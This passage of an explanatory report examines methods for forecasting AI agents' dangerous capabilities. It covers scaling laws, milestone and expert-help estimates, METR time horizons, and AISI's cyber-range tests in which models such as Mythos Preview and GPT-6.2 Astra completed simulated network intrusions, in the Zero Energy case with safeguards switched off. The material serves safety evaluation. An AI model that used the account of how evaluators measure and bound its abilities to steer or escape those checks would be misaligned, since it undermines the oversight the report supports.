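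The bound also applies only to the set-up the evaluators tested, and only if the runs are independent. A hundred runs with the same faulty tool might all fail for the same reason, and fixing the tool could raise the pass rate far above 3% without any change to the model.

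## Predicting agent performance from scores on other benchmarks

Most models have published results on ordinary benchmarks, such as exams, school mathematics and short programming problems. If those results predict how well a model works as an agent, evaluators can estimate its success without running it as an agent or knowing its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

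An ordinary scaling law describes one family of models trained in the same way, and most families contain only a few sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled many families by replacing training compute with a general measure of ability calculated from benchmark results.

Ruan and colleagues first compiled a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. All were base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

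Principal component analysis then reduces the eight scores to a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component (PC1) accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97%. PC1 is roughly an average of all eight scores, so the researchers interpret it as general ability. PC2 emphasises mathematics and programming, and PC3 mainly programming.

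The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve that links the components to success on a new task:

log-odds of success = b₁ × PC1 + b₂ × PC2 + b₃ × PC3 + a

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%. The values of a and the three b's come from models that have already attempted the task.

Within a family, PC1 rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The researchers could therefore convert any model's benchmark profile into the amount of compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For a task about unscrambling words, the fitted law is

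log-odds of success = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11

where C is this Llama 2 equivalent in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 84 units, for which the formula gives 9% accuracy. The 70-billion version took 840 units, which gives 44%. A model from another family that the law rates as equal to the larger Llama also gets a prediction of 44%, whatever its actual compute.

### Tasks once called emergent

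Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and used them to predict the scores of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because many of the 47 models had close to perfect scores.

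The curves predicted where accuracy would start rising sharply, even on tasks where the models used to fit them scored only slightly above chance. Predictions based on training compute had much larger errors. In May 2024 the researchers published their formulas as predictions about future models. Four months later they tested the formulas on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts for the four tasks remained accurate. This is better evidence than the original test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not exist yet.

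The method was less accurate at predicting how well models transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, where the predicted curve had the wrong shape. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their eight benchmarks covers the skill involved. They later used a newer, harder set of benchmarks, but left out those on which no open model had yet scored above a trivial level.

The cut-off also made the test somewhat easier than it sounds, because it sorted models by compute and some small models are very capable. Microsoft's Phi-2, trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, was grouped with the weak models but solved 49% of HumanEval problems, while the largest Llama 2, trained with 37 times the compute, was grouped with the strong models and solved 30%. The researchers repeated the exercise with models sorted by their accuracy on the task itself. The three-component forecasts had a clearly lower overall error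 than compute-based ones in seven of the eight combinations of task and sorting rule.

Some of the fitted formulas are odd. The one for three-digit subtraction gives by far the most weight to XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A gain of one percentage point on XWinograd multiplies the predicted odds of subtracting correctly by 1.4, while a higher score on Winogrande, a similar test in English, lowers them. Understanding pronouns seems to have little to do with subtraction, so XWinograd scores probably just happened to separate the models that could subtract from those that could not. If so, the formula will fail when a developer trains a model in a way that breaks the pattern.

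### From weaker agents to GPT-4

Ruan and colleagues used 27 instruction-tuned models' scores on other benchmarks to predict their overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each collection (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to models at roughly GPT-3.5's level and below. The predictions for the held-out models were accurate, even though the fitted models scored more than 10 points lower. HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, had a large weight in both formulas, so skill at such problems was a good predictor of agent performance.

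This test does extrapolate from weaker agents to stronger ones, but it includes only two predictions on one benchmark and one on the other. In an appendix, the researchers tried a harder version on AgentBench, fitting the weakest 80% of models and predicting the rest. The forecasts followed the general trend but were too low, whereas an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would prefer forecasts that were too high.

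Both targets are also averages over a varied set of tasks, which, as with multiple-choice benchmarks, are easier to predict than single tasks.

### Forecasting from the calendar

Ruan and colleagues' curves predict how well a model with a given benchmark profile will do, but not when such a model will exist. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added the missing step in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which compares six forecasting methods. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then predicts the benchmark score directly, or first predicts either PC1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A model with a 100-point Elo lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

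The researchers tested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each route to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that beat every earlier model. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through PC1 | Through Elo |
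|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

Release date is a poor predictor for models in general, since developers release weak models every month. It works better for frontier models because the best available PC1 or Elo rises steadily over time. Using PC1 as the intermediate step gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their forecasts. Nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores needed for PC1. They caution that few frontier models were available for the test, so the errors in the table are noisy.

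An error of 9.5 points matters more for predicting when a benchmark score will be reached if scores are rising slowly. In the steep middle of the benchmark's S-curve, where scores might rise by 30 points a year, the error amounts to about four months. Near zero, where they might rise by one point a year, it amounts to nine and a half years, which makes the prediction useless for setting a date.

For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They used a plain harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they used results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert's reference solution.

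Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs with the plain harness and 62% with the best public one, so the researchers made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast assumes the plain harness, and the high-elicitation forecast also draws on the best published results.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
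| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

Neither forecast accounted for models that improve by using more computing time on each problem, an approach OpenAI's o1 had introduced a few months earlier. Apollo Research, the safety organisation where several of the researchers worked, noted that some of them considered the estimates too conservative for this reason.

### Marking the forecast for SWE-bench Verified

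At the end of 2025, the high-elicitation forecast looked somewhat too high. Anthropic had reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, which was six points below the forecast. That error is within the typical error of the backtests, and it is small for a forecast made almost a year ahead, especially since developers considerably changed how they trained models in that time.

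The score is less reliable than it seemed when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed on all 82, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and no model could reach the forecast 87% by skill alone.

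The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a flawed test that would reject a correct independent solution. Nobody knows how much the flawed tests and the training exposure offset each other, so a score of 81% might reflect an ability well above or below what the forecasters had in mind. Their S-curve also assumed a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling is lower, scores will level off sooner and the forecast will be too high, even if models improve as expected.

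The other forecasts are harder to check. The low-elicitation forecasts apply to a plain harness that developers do not use for their published results. Developers have often counted a Cybench task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Cybench also has only 40 tasks, so the 55% and 66% forecasts differ by four or five tasks.

Developers have begun to move to a harder successor because, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the strongest models are nearing the ceiling of the older benchmarks. Any forecast tied to a single benchmark has this problem if models reach the benchmark's ceiling before the date it predicts for.

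### A hundred cheap questions

Pimpale and colleagues summarised each model in one number. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, instead used individual questions, looking for about 100 ordinary benchmark questions that would together predict a model's score as an agent. They estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600. Running the 100 questions costs less than a hundredth as much as a full agent evaluation.

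The researchers used 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and almost 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, they picked questions that the better agents tended to get right and the worse ones wrong, or the reverse. Some of the chosen questions also had to reflect broad differences between the models across the full set of questions. They then used a linear regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, they removed one model, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for all 14 models.

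| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by browsing and using tools | 5.8 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs that involve images | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 |

The average error over the four benchmarks was 3.8 points, which is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the models' scores are. If 14 models had scores spread evenly between 70% and 80%, guessing 75% for each would give an average error of about 2.5 points without showing which models are better. Closely spaced scores could also explain why the predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but ranked the models least accurately.

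The test also provides little evidence about stronger models, because it mostly fills gaps between models already in the data. It requires extrapolation to a stronger model only when the best model is left out, which happens once in 14 rounds for each benchmark. If the prediction for the best model were off by 14 points and the other 13 were each off by 3, the average error would still be 3.8 points.

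Removing one model also often leaves a similar one in the set, since 11 of the 14 models have at least one other from the same developer, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A stricter test would fit the method to models released before a certain date and predict all the later ones, as Pimpale and colleagues did in their backtests. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on future models resembling the ones they used, and recommend updating the set regularly.

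### What a general score can miss

Of the 100 questions that PACE selected for SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding and few involve writing code, even though the task is to repair code from a written description. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models already handle the coding questions, so those questions do little to show which model is better. Visual puzzles separate the strongest models from the rest.

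This makes sense as a way to predict scores, but the proxy therefore measures how advanced a model is in general and barely measures programming. If a developer trained a model intensively on repairing software or on hacking and did nothing for its visual reasoning, the proxy could miss the improvement.

In psychological testing, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the construct validity of the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, applying their method to 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variation and was largely a proxy for model size. In a typical fit, parameter count alone explained about half of the differences between models on that component.

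Kearns then tried to predict each task from the other 18, fitting the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores and predicting the highest 20%. On average, the components predicted scores much better than model size did, but their accuracy varied greatly by task. They did well on a task about reading tables of penguins, where a typical error would have put the forecast for a model with a true accuracy of 50% at 42% or 58%. On a task about working out when a person could have fitted another activity into a described day, a typical error would have put the forecast for such a model at 4% or 96%.

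He proposes a model that accounts for size separately and allows for measurement error. Its error was lower than that of Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks and on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). His evidence that a single component is too crude is stronger than his evidence that his own model predicts better.

Ruan and colleagues' data contain a clear case in which ranking two models by general ability would misidentify which is better at coding. The largest Llama 2 beats CodeLlama 34B, a version of Llama trained further on code, by about 15 points on MMLU. It also leads on HellaSwag, Winogrande and every other listed benchmark except HumanEval, where CodeLlama solves 48% of the problems and Llama 2 solves 30%.

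With three components, the method can represent this difference because the table included HumanEval, which gave programming its own component. None of the eight benchmarks tests breaking into networks or handling pathogens, so if a developer improves those skills separately, no component will reflect it. An evaluator could add such tests to the table, but only tests on which models already differ will have any effect, because a test on which every model scores zero adds no variation.

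Chatbot Arena ratings have another weakness because they measure what people like in a chat. Kearns also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted comparisons on the site.

### Separating the model, the harness and the task

A single benchmark score also hides which tasks an agent can do. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, point out that agents fail different tasks for different reasons, and they try to predict success one task at a time. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. Their version splits an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the harness:

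log-odds of success = model ability + harness ability − task difficulty

Suppose a model has an ability of 1, its harness adds 0.5, and a task has a difficulty of 3. The log-odds of success are 1 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the agent succeeds 18% of the time. A harness that adds 1.5 would raise this to 38%.

The formula can be used as a rough check on Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the plain harness to the best one raised its success rate from 33% to 62%, or by 1.2 in log-odds. Adding the same gain to the low-elicitation forecast of 54% gives 80%, which is closer to Claude Opus 4.5's score than the published high-elicitation forecast was. This one match could easily be a coincidence, especially on a flawed benchmark, but separating the harness from the model at least shows how much of a forecast depends on each.

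Ge and colleagues also estimate the difficulty of tasks that no agent has attempted. They fit a regression to features of known tasks, such as the problem description, the correct solution and the tests that a solution must pass. On four coding benchmarks, the estimates predicted success significantly better than each agent's average did. An evaluator could in principle estimate the difficulty of a new intrusion exercise before running any agent on it. However, the researchers judged their predictions by whether successful runs tended to get higher probabilities than failed ones. This tests ranking, so the predictions could pass even if every probability were too low.

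The method cannot predict the performance of a model outside its data, because that model has no ability score. Predicting future models therefore still requires a separate forecast of how ability will rise. The method also gives each model only one ability score, even though it treats every task separately, so a model predicted to do better on easy bug fixes is also predicted to do better on hard hacking exercises.

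### From a general index to a date

The most prominent general score today is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI produces it. Because the benchmarks overlap, new ones can replace old ones as models reach the maximum scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) a score of 167, and its trend line since September 2024 rises by about 14 points a year. This steady rise makes the index an appealing way to predict when models will gain dangerous abilities.

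To predict success on a dangerous task from the index, a forecaster still needs a curve linking the two. Of the studies above, only the one by Pimpale and colleagues includes a hacking benchmark, Cybench, and none covers biology. They could forecast performance on Cybench because the models they tested already solved some of its exercises.

If every model fails the task, many different curves relating index score to success rate fit equally well. Suppose the strongest model has an index of 167 and would complete a certain intrusion 0.7% of the time. There is then about a 93% chance that ten test runs would all fail. If each further index point adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success, the success rate reaches 50% at an index of 177, which models would reach in about nine months on trend. If each point adds 0.2, the success rate reaches 50% at an index of 192, in about 21 months.

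Results from older models would hardly help testers choose between the two curves. For a model ten points lower on the index, the steep curve gives a success rate of 0.005% and the shallow one 0.09%. Testers would need several thousand runs of the older model to distinguish the two rates.

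## Counting partial progress on long dangerous tasks

An agent that fails a long task every time may still get further through it than its predecessor did. Testers can test each stage separately and combine the results into an estimated success rate, or they can run the agent from the beginning and count the steps it completes. Both forecasts rely on assumptions about how the steps relate to one another.

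### Two estimates of a rate too low to observe

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate the success rate on tasks that a model almost never completes. The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with all the earlier work already done for it, and record how often it reaches the next milestone. They then multiply the rates:

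P(whole task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching the second milestone from a start where the first is complete.

This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If a task has four milestones and the agent reaches each one 10% of the time, testers would need about 10,000 complete runs to see a single success. With 100 attempts at each milestone, they would see about ten successes at every stage. The product of the four estimated success rates would have a standard error of about 60% of its value, which is imprecise but enough to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100.

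Phuong and colleagues suggested the other method, expert best-of-N, for tasks on which the agent cannot get past a milestone. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information. Converting the bits back into a probability gives

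P(whole task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

with one factor for each action. If the expert picks the first, first and third proposals in a three-action task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

### How the estimates compared with real success rates

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods on ten harmless tasks that models complete often enough to measure directly. The tasks included puzzles, short programs and calculations on a data file, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six of them and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four. The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

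| Task | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice, using its output | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 32% | 1.7% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles from folder to folder | 39% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 5.5% | 95% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 0.4% | 96% |

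The milestone estimates were too low on all ten tasks, by an average of 14 percentage points. On seven tasks, the observed rate was above the upper end of the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

The errors arose because agents often reached the right final answer without passing every milestone, not because of the multiplication. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted every milestone answer correctly and in order, the estimates matched the observed rates well on nine of the ten tasks. In the folder puzzle, 46% of runs met this strict standard, while 79% ended with the right answer. The higher figure is the relevant one because an attacker cares only about the final result. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with a strict sequence, and they expect larger errors on tasks that allow several orders.

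The program-editing task is the closest to the intended use because success was rare. The milestone estimate was one-thirtieth of the observed rate of 3%, and the top of its interval was only 0.3%. The observed rate is based on only three successes, but the true rate is unlikely to be below about 0.6%.

The check was also easier than a real evaluation in one respect, because Højmark and colleagues started each milestone from the model's own successful runs, whereas Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. The good match under strict scoring therefore does not show how well the method works when the starting points come from human-written solutions.

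The expert-help estimates were much worse. None was above 14%, although half of the observed success rates were above 75%. The estimates are too low because the formula halves them at every action, even when the expert accepts the model's first proposal. Eight such actions give an estimate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%. This was the estimate for the doubling task that GPT-3.5 completed 96% of the time. Over 20 actions, an agent that needed no help would get an estimate of about 1 in a million.

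Rescaling the bits would not fix this. An evaluator could add trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing a greeting, until it took as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would have the same bit count but very different success rates, so no formula could convert bits into probabilities for both. Bits might still rank several models on one task, but Højmark and colleagues did not test that. Both methods tend to underestimate success rates, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

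### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

Phuong and colleagues applied the milestone method to tasks related to autonomous replication. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. From these forty failures per model, the researchers put each model's chance of completing the task in a single run below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% probability. Forty failed complete runs would have supported a bound of only about 9%, by the usual inference from zero successes, so multiplying across milestones made the bound more than 200 times lower.

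That step is valid only if every route to the goal passes through all four milestones. The agent's success rates from prepared starts must also match the rates it would have if it reached those points by itself. The bound also assumes that the milestones provide independent evidence, which is false if one faulty tool caused all forty failures.

The calculation also needs a starting belief about each milestone's success rate. Phuong and colleagues assumed that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, independently for each milestone. Under this assumption, a task looks harder the more milestones the evaluator divides it into. With no test runs, it would give an upper bound of 34% for a task with four milestones and about 1 in 200,000 for one with twenty.

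*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) is a reanalysis that does not use these starting beliefs. Rather than analysing a single run, it calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If the agent had an 8.8% success rate at every milestone, forty failures would occur 2.5% of the time (0.912⁴⁰), so at 97.5% confidence the test results cannot rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.006%, or about 1 in 16,600.

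An attempt is one try at one milestone. How quickly the risk grows with more attempts depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails.

| After a failed attempt | Attempts for which the risk stays below 1% |
|---|---|
| The agent has to start the task again | 185 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has reached | 10 |

The figure of 185 comes from a computer-assisted proof, and the researchers' simpler formula gives 169. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes, but they don't have to be consecutive. At an 8.8% success rate, it has a 0.8% chance of getting them within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within eleven. Within 100 attempts, its chance is 98%. An agent that starts again after each failure would still have a chance below 0.6%. The same forty failures are therefore consistent with near-certain success for an agent that keeps its progress and makes 100 attempts.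 Real intrusions probably fall between these two cases, since an intruder who controls one machine often still controls it after failing to reach the next.

Even the limit of ten attempts holds only if no earlier experience raises the agent's chance of success above the rate from the prepared start, so it does not apply to an agent that learns from its mistakes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this link between the tests and real use the transport assumption, and stress that the tests provide no evidence for it.

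### An average of 16 steps out of 32

Evaluators can avoid prepared starts by counting steps in complete runs, where the agent has to reach each stage by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten runs each of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its runs.

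We can infer little about completion from an average of 16 steps alone. The average would be 16 if every run stopped after 16 steps and none finished, but also if half of the runs finished and the rest failed at the first step. An average of 22 is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 69%.

The average also depends on how the designers divided the attack into steps. If they had counted the first ten steps as one, and every Opus 4.6 run had passed all ten, its average would have been 7 out of 23 steps (30%) instead of 16 out of 32 (50%), even though the model had done exactly the same things.

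To get from an average to a completion rate, a forecaster can start from the earlier formula for equal, independent steps without retries: a run gets through at least k steps with probability qᵏ, where q is the success rate per step. Adding up these probabilities gives the average:

average steps = q + q² + q³ + … + q³²

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate (q) of about 95.3%, which gives about a 22% chance of completing all 32 steps (q³²). The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives a per-step rate of 97.6% and a 46% chance of completion.

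| Model | Average steps | Completion implied by equal steps | Observed completions | Chance of so few completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 | 25% |

The formula predicted too many completions for both models, about seven in the 20 runs when three occurred. It implied a 91% chance that Opus 4.6 would succeed at least once in ten runs, so it would have dated the first completion slightly too early.

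But this is weak evidence against equal steps, because ten runs also measure the average poorly. If the formula were right, the standard error of Opus 4.6's average would be about 3.6 steps. A forecaster can also use the data better by including the number of completions. Opus 4.6's runs contain about 160 passed steps and ten failures, which gives a success rate of 160/170, or 94.1%, per step and a predicted completion rate of 14%. For Mythos Preview, 220 passed steps and seven failures give 96.9% per step and a predicted completion rate of 37%. With only ten runs per model, the observed completions are well within the range that chance could produce at these rates.

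The assumption that a run ends at its first failure is harder to defend. Agents on the range can try again after a failure until they have used 100 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Some failed runs may therefore have only run out of tokens. In the extreme case, an agent that completed 16 steps per 100 million tokens would fail every run under the current limit but could finish them all with 200 million. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker could easily afford the extra tokens.

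### What one hard step would change

The steps of a real attack are unlikely to be equally difficult. In a hypothetical 32-step attack, the seventeenth step succeeds only 5% of the time and each of the others succeeds 99.5% of the time. The average run again completes 16 steps, but only 4% of runs finish, and there is a 64% chance that ten runs would all fail. If a new model succeeds at the seventeenth step 47% of the time and does no better on the others, the average rises to 22 steps and the completion rate to 40%.

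AISI's averages are consistent with steps that are all equally hard or with a single bottleneck, but the completion rate would have roughly doubled between the two models in the first case and risen tenfold in the second. The stopping points of the runs would help distinguish the two cases. If each step had a 95.3% success rate, about a fifth of runs would fail within the first five steps. With the bottleneck, only about 2% would, and most failed runs would stop just before the hard step. A list of stopping points would therefore be more useful to a forecaster than the average.

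A bottleneck also makes human help far more valuable. If a person completed the seventeenth step for the weaker model in this example, its success rate would rise from 4% to 86%. A test of unaided completion would show almost none of this effect.

AISI's results show signs of such obstacles. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open-weight models to closed ones. GLM-5.2 progressed much like Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled. It had also matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's tests of single hacking skills, but over the whole range it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. A forecaster who looked only at single skills or at the first 11 steps would have overestimated it. AISI points out that these results do not show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may lose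 track of a long plan.

The same problem affected a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network parts, so the failure didn't measure its skill with industrial systems. Starting the model beyond the office network would have tested that skill directly. Prepared starts may be more useful for locating bottlenecks like this one than for producing a number to multiply.

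### From a few completions to all of them

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10.

Ten runs per version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled, even though completions rose from three to six. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence that the newer version was better. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can change its estimates as much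 as a new release can, which is a problem for forecasts based on release dates.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

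Engadget reports that AISI's own specialists had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It is unclear how they made this prediction, so its failure does not test any particular surrogate. But it shows that experience with earlier ranges and models was not enough to predict when a model would solve the next one.

Counting milestones is also harder on a range like this, because nobody can list the steps of an attack that the designers did not plan. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems without first taking over machines that the designers had intended as obstacles. An estimate that required success at that stage would have been too low, for the same reason as in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. The mistake also made the range easier than intended. AISI had switched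 off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. The results therefore do not show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

Time and cost distinguish the two Astra models on this range, but completion rates no longer do. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

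## Using task length to forecast dangerous capabilities

METR's time horizon scores each model in hours of human work, not hours of the model's running time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If horizons keep growing at a steady rate, a forecaster who can estimate how long a dangerous task would take an expert can also estimate when models' horizons will reach that length.

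### From human times to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each model attempted every task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

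success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

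These rates are averages over tasks of a given length, and success on individual tasks varies widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour intrusion could belong to any of these groups.

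Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons had doubled about every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

METR has revised these numbers twice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, a penalty on β that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

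Later models allow a rough test of the 2025 trend. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of 4.9 hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The faster doubling time of 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found among 2024 models gives 7.7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The long-run trend would have predicted a 12-hour horizon almost nine months too late, and the faster trend three months too late. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but a METR researcher also wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that software forecasts made in mid-January for all of 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

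### A constant chance of failure

METR reports 50% horizons because they are the easiest to estimate, but some uses need much higher reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the formula for a chain of equal, independent steps, with minutes in place of steps:

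success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

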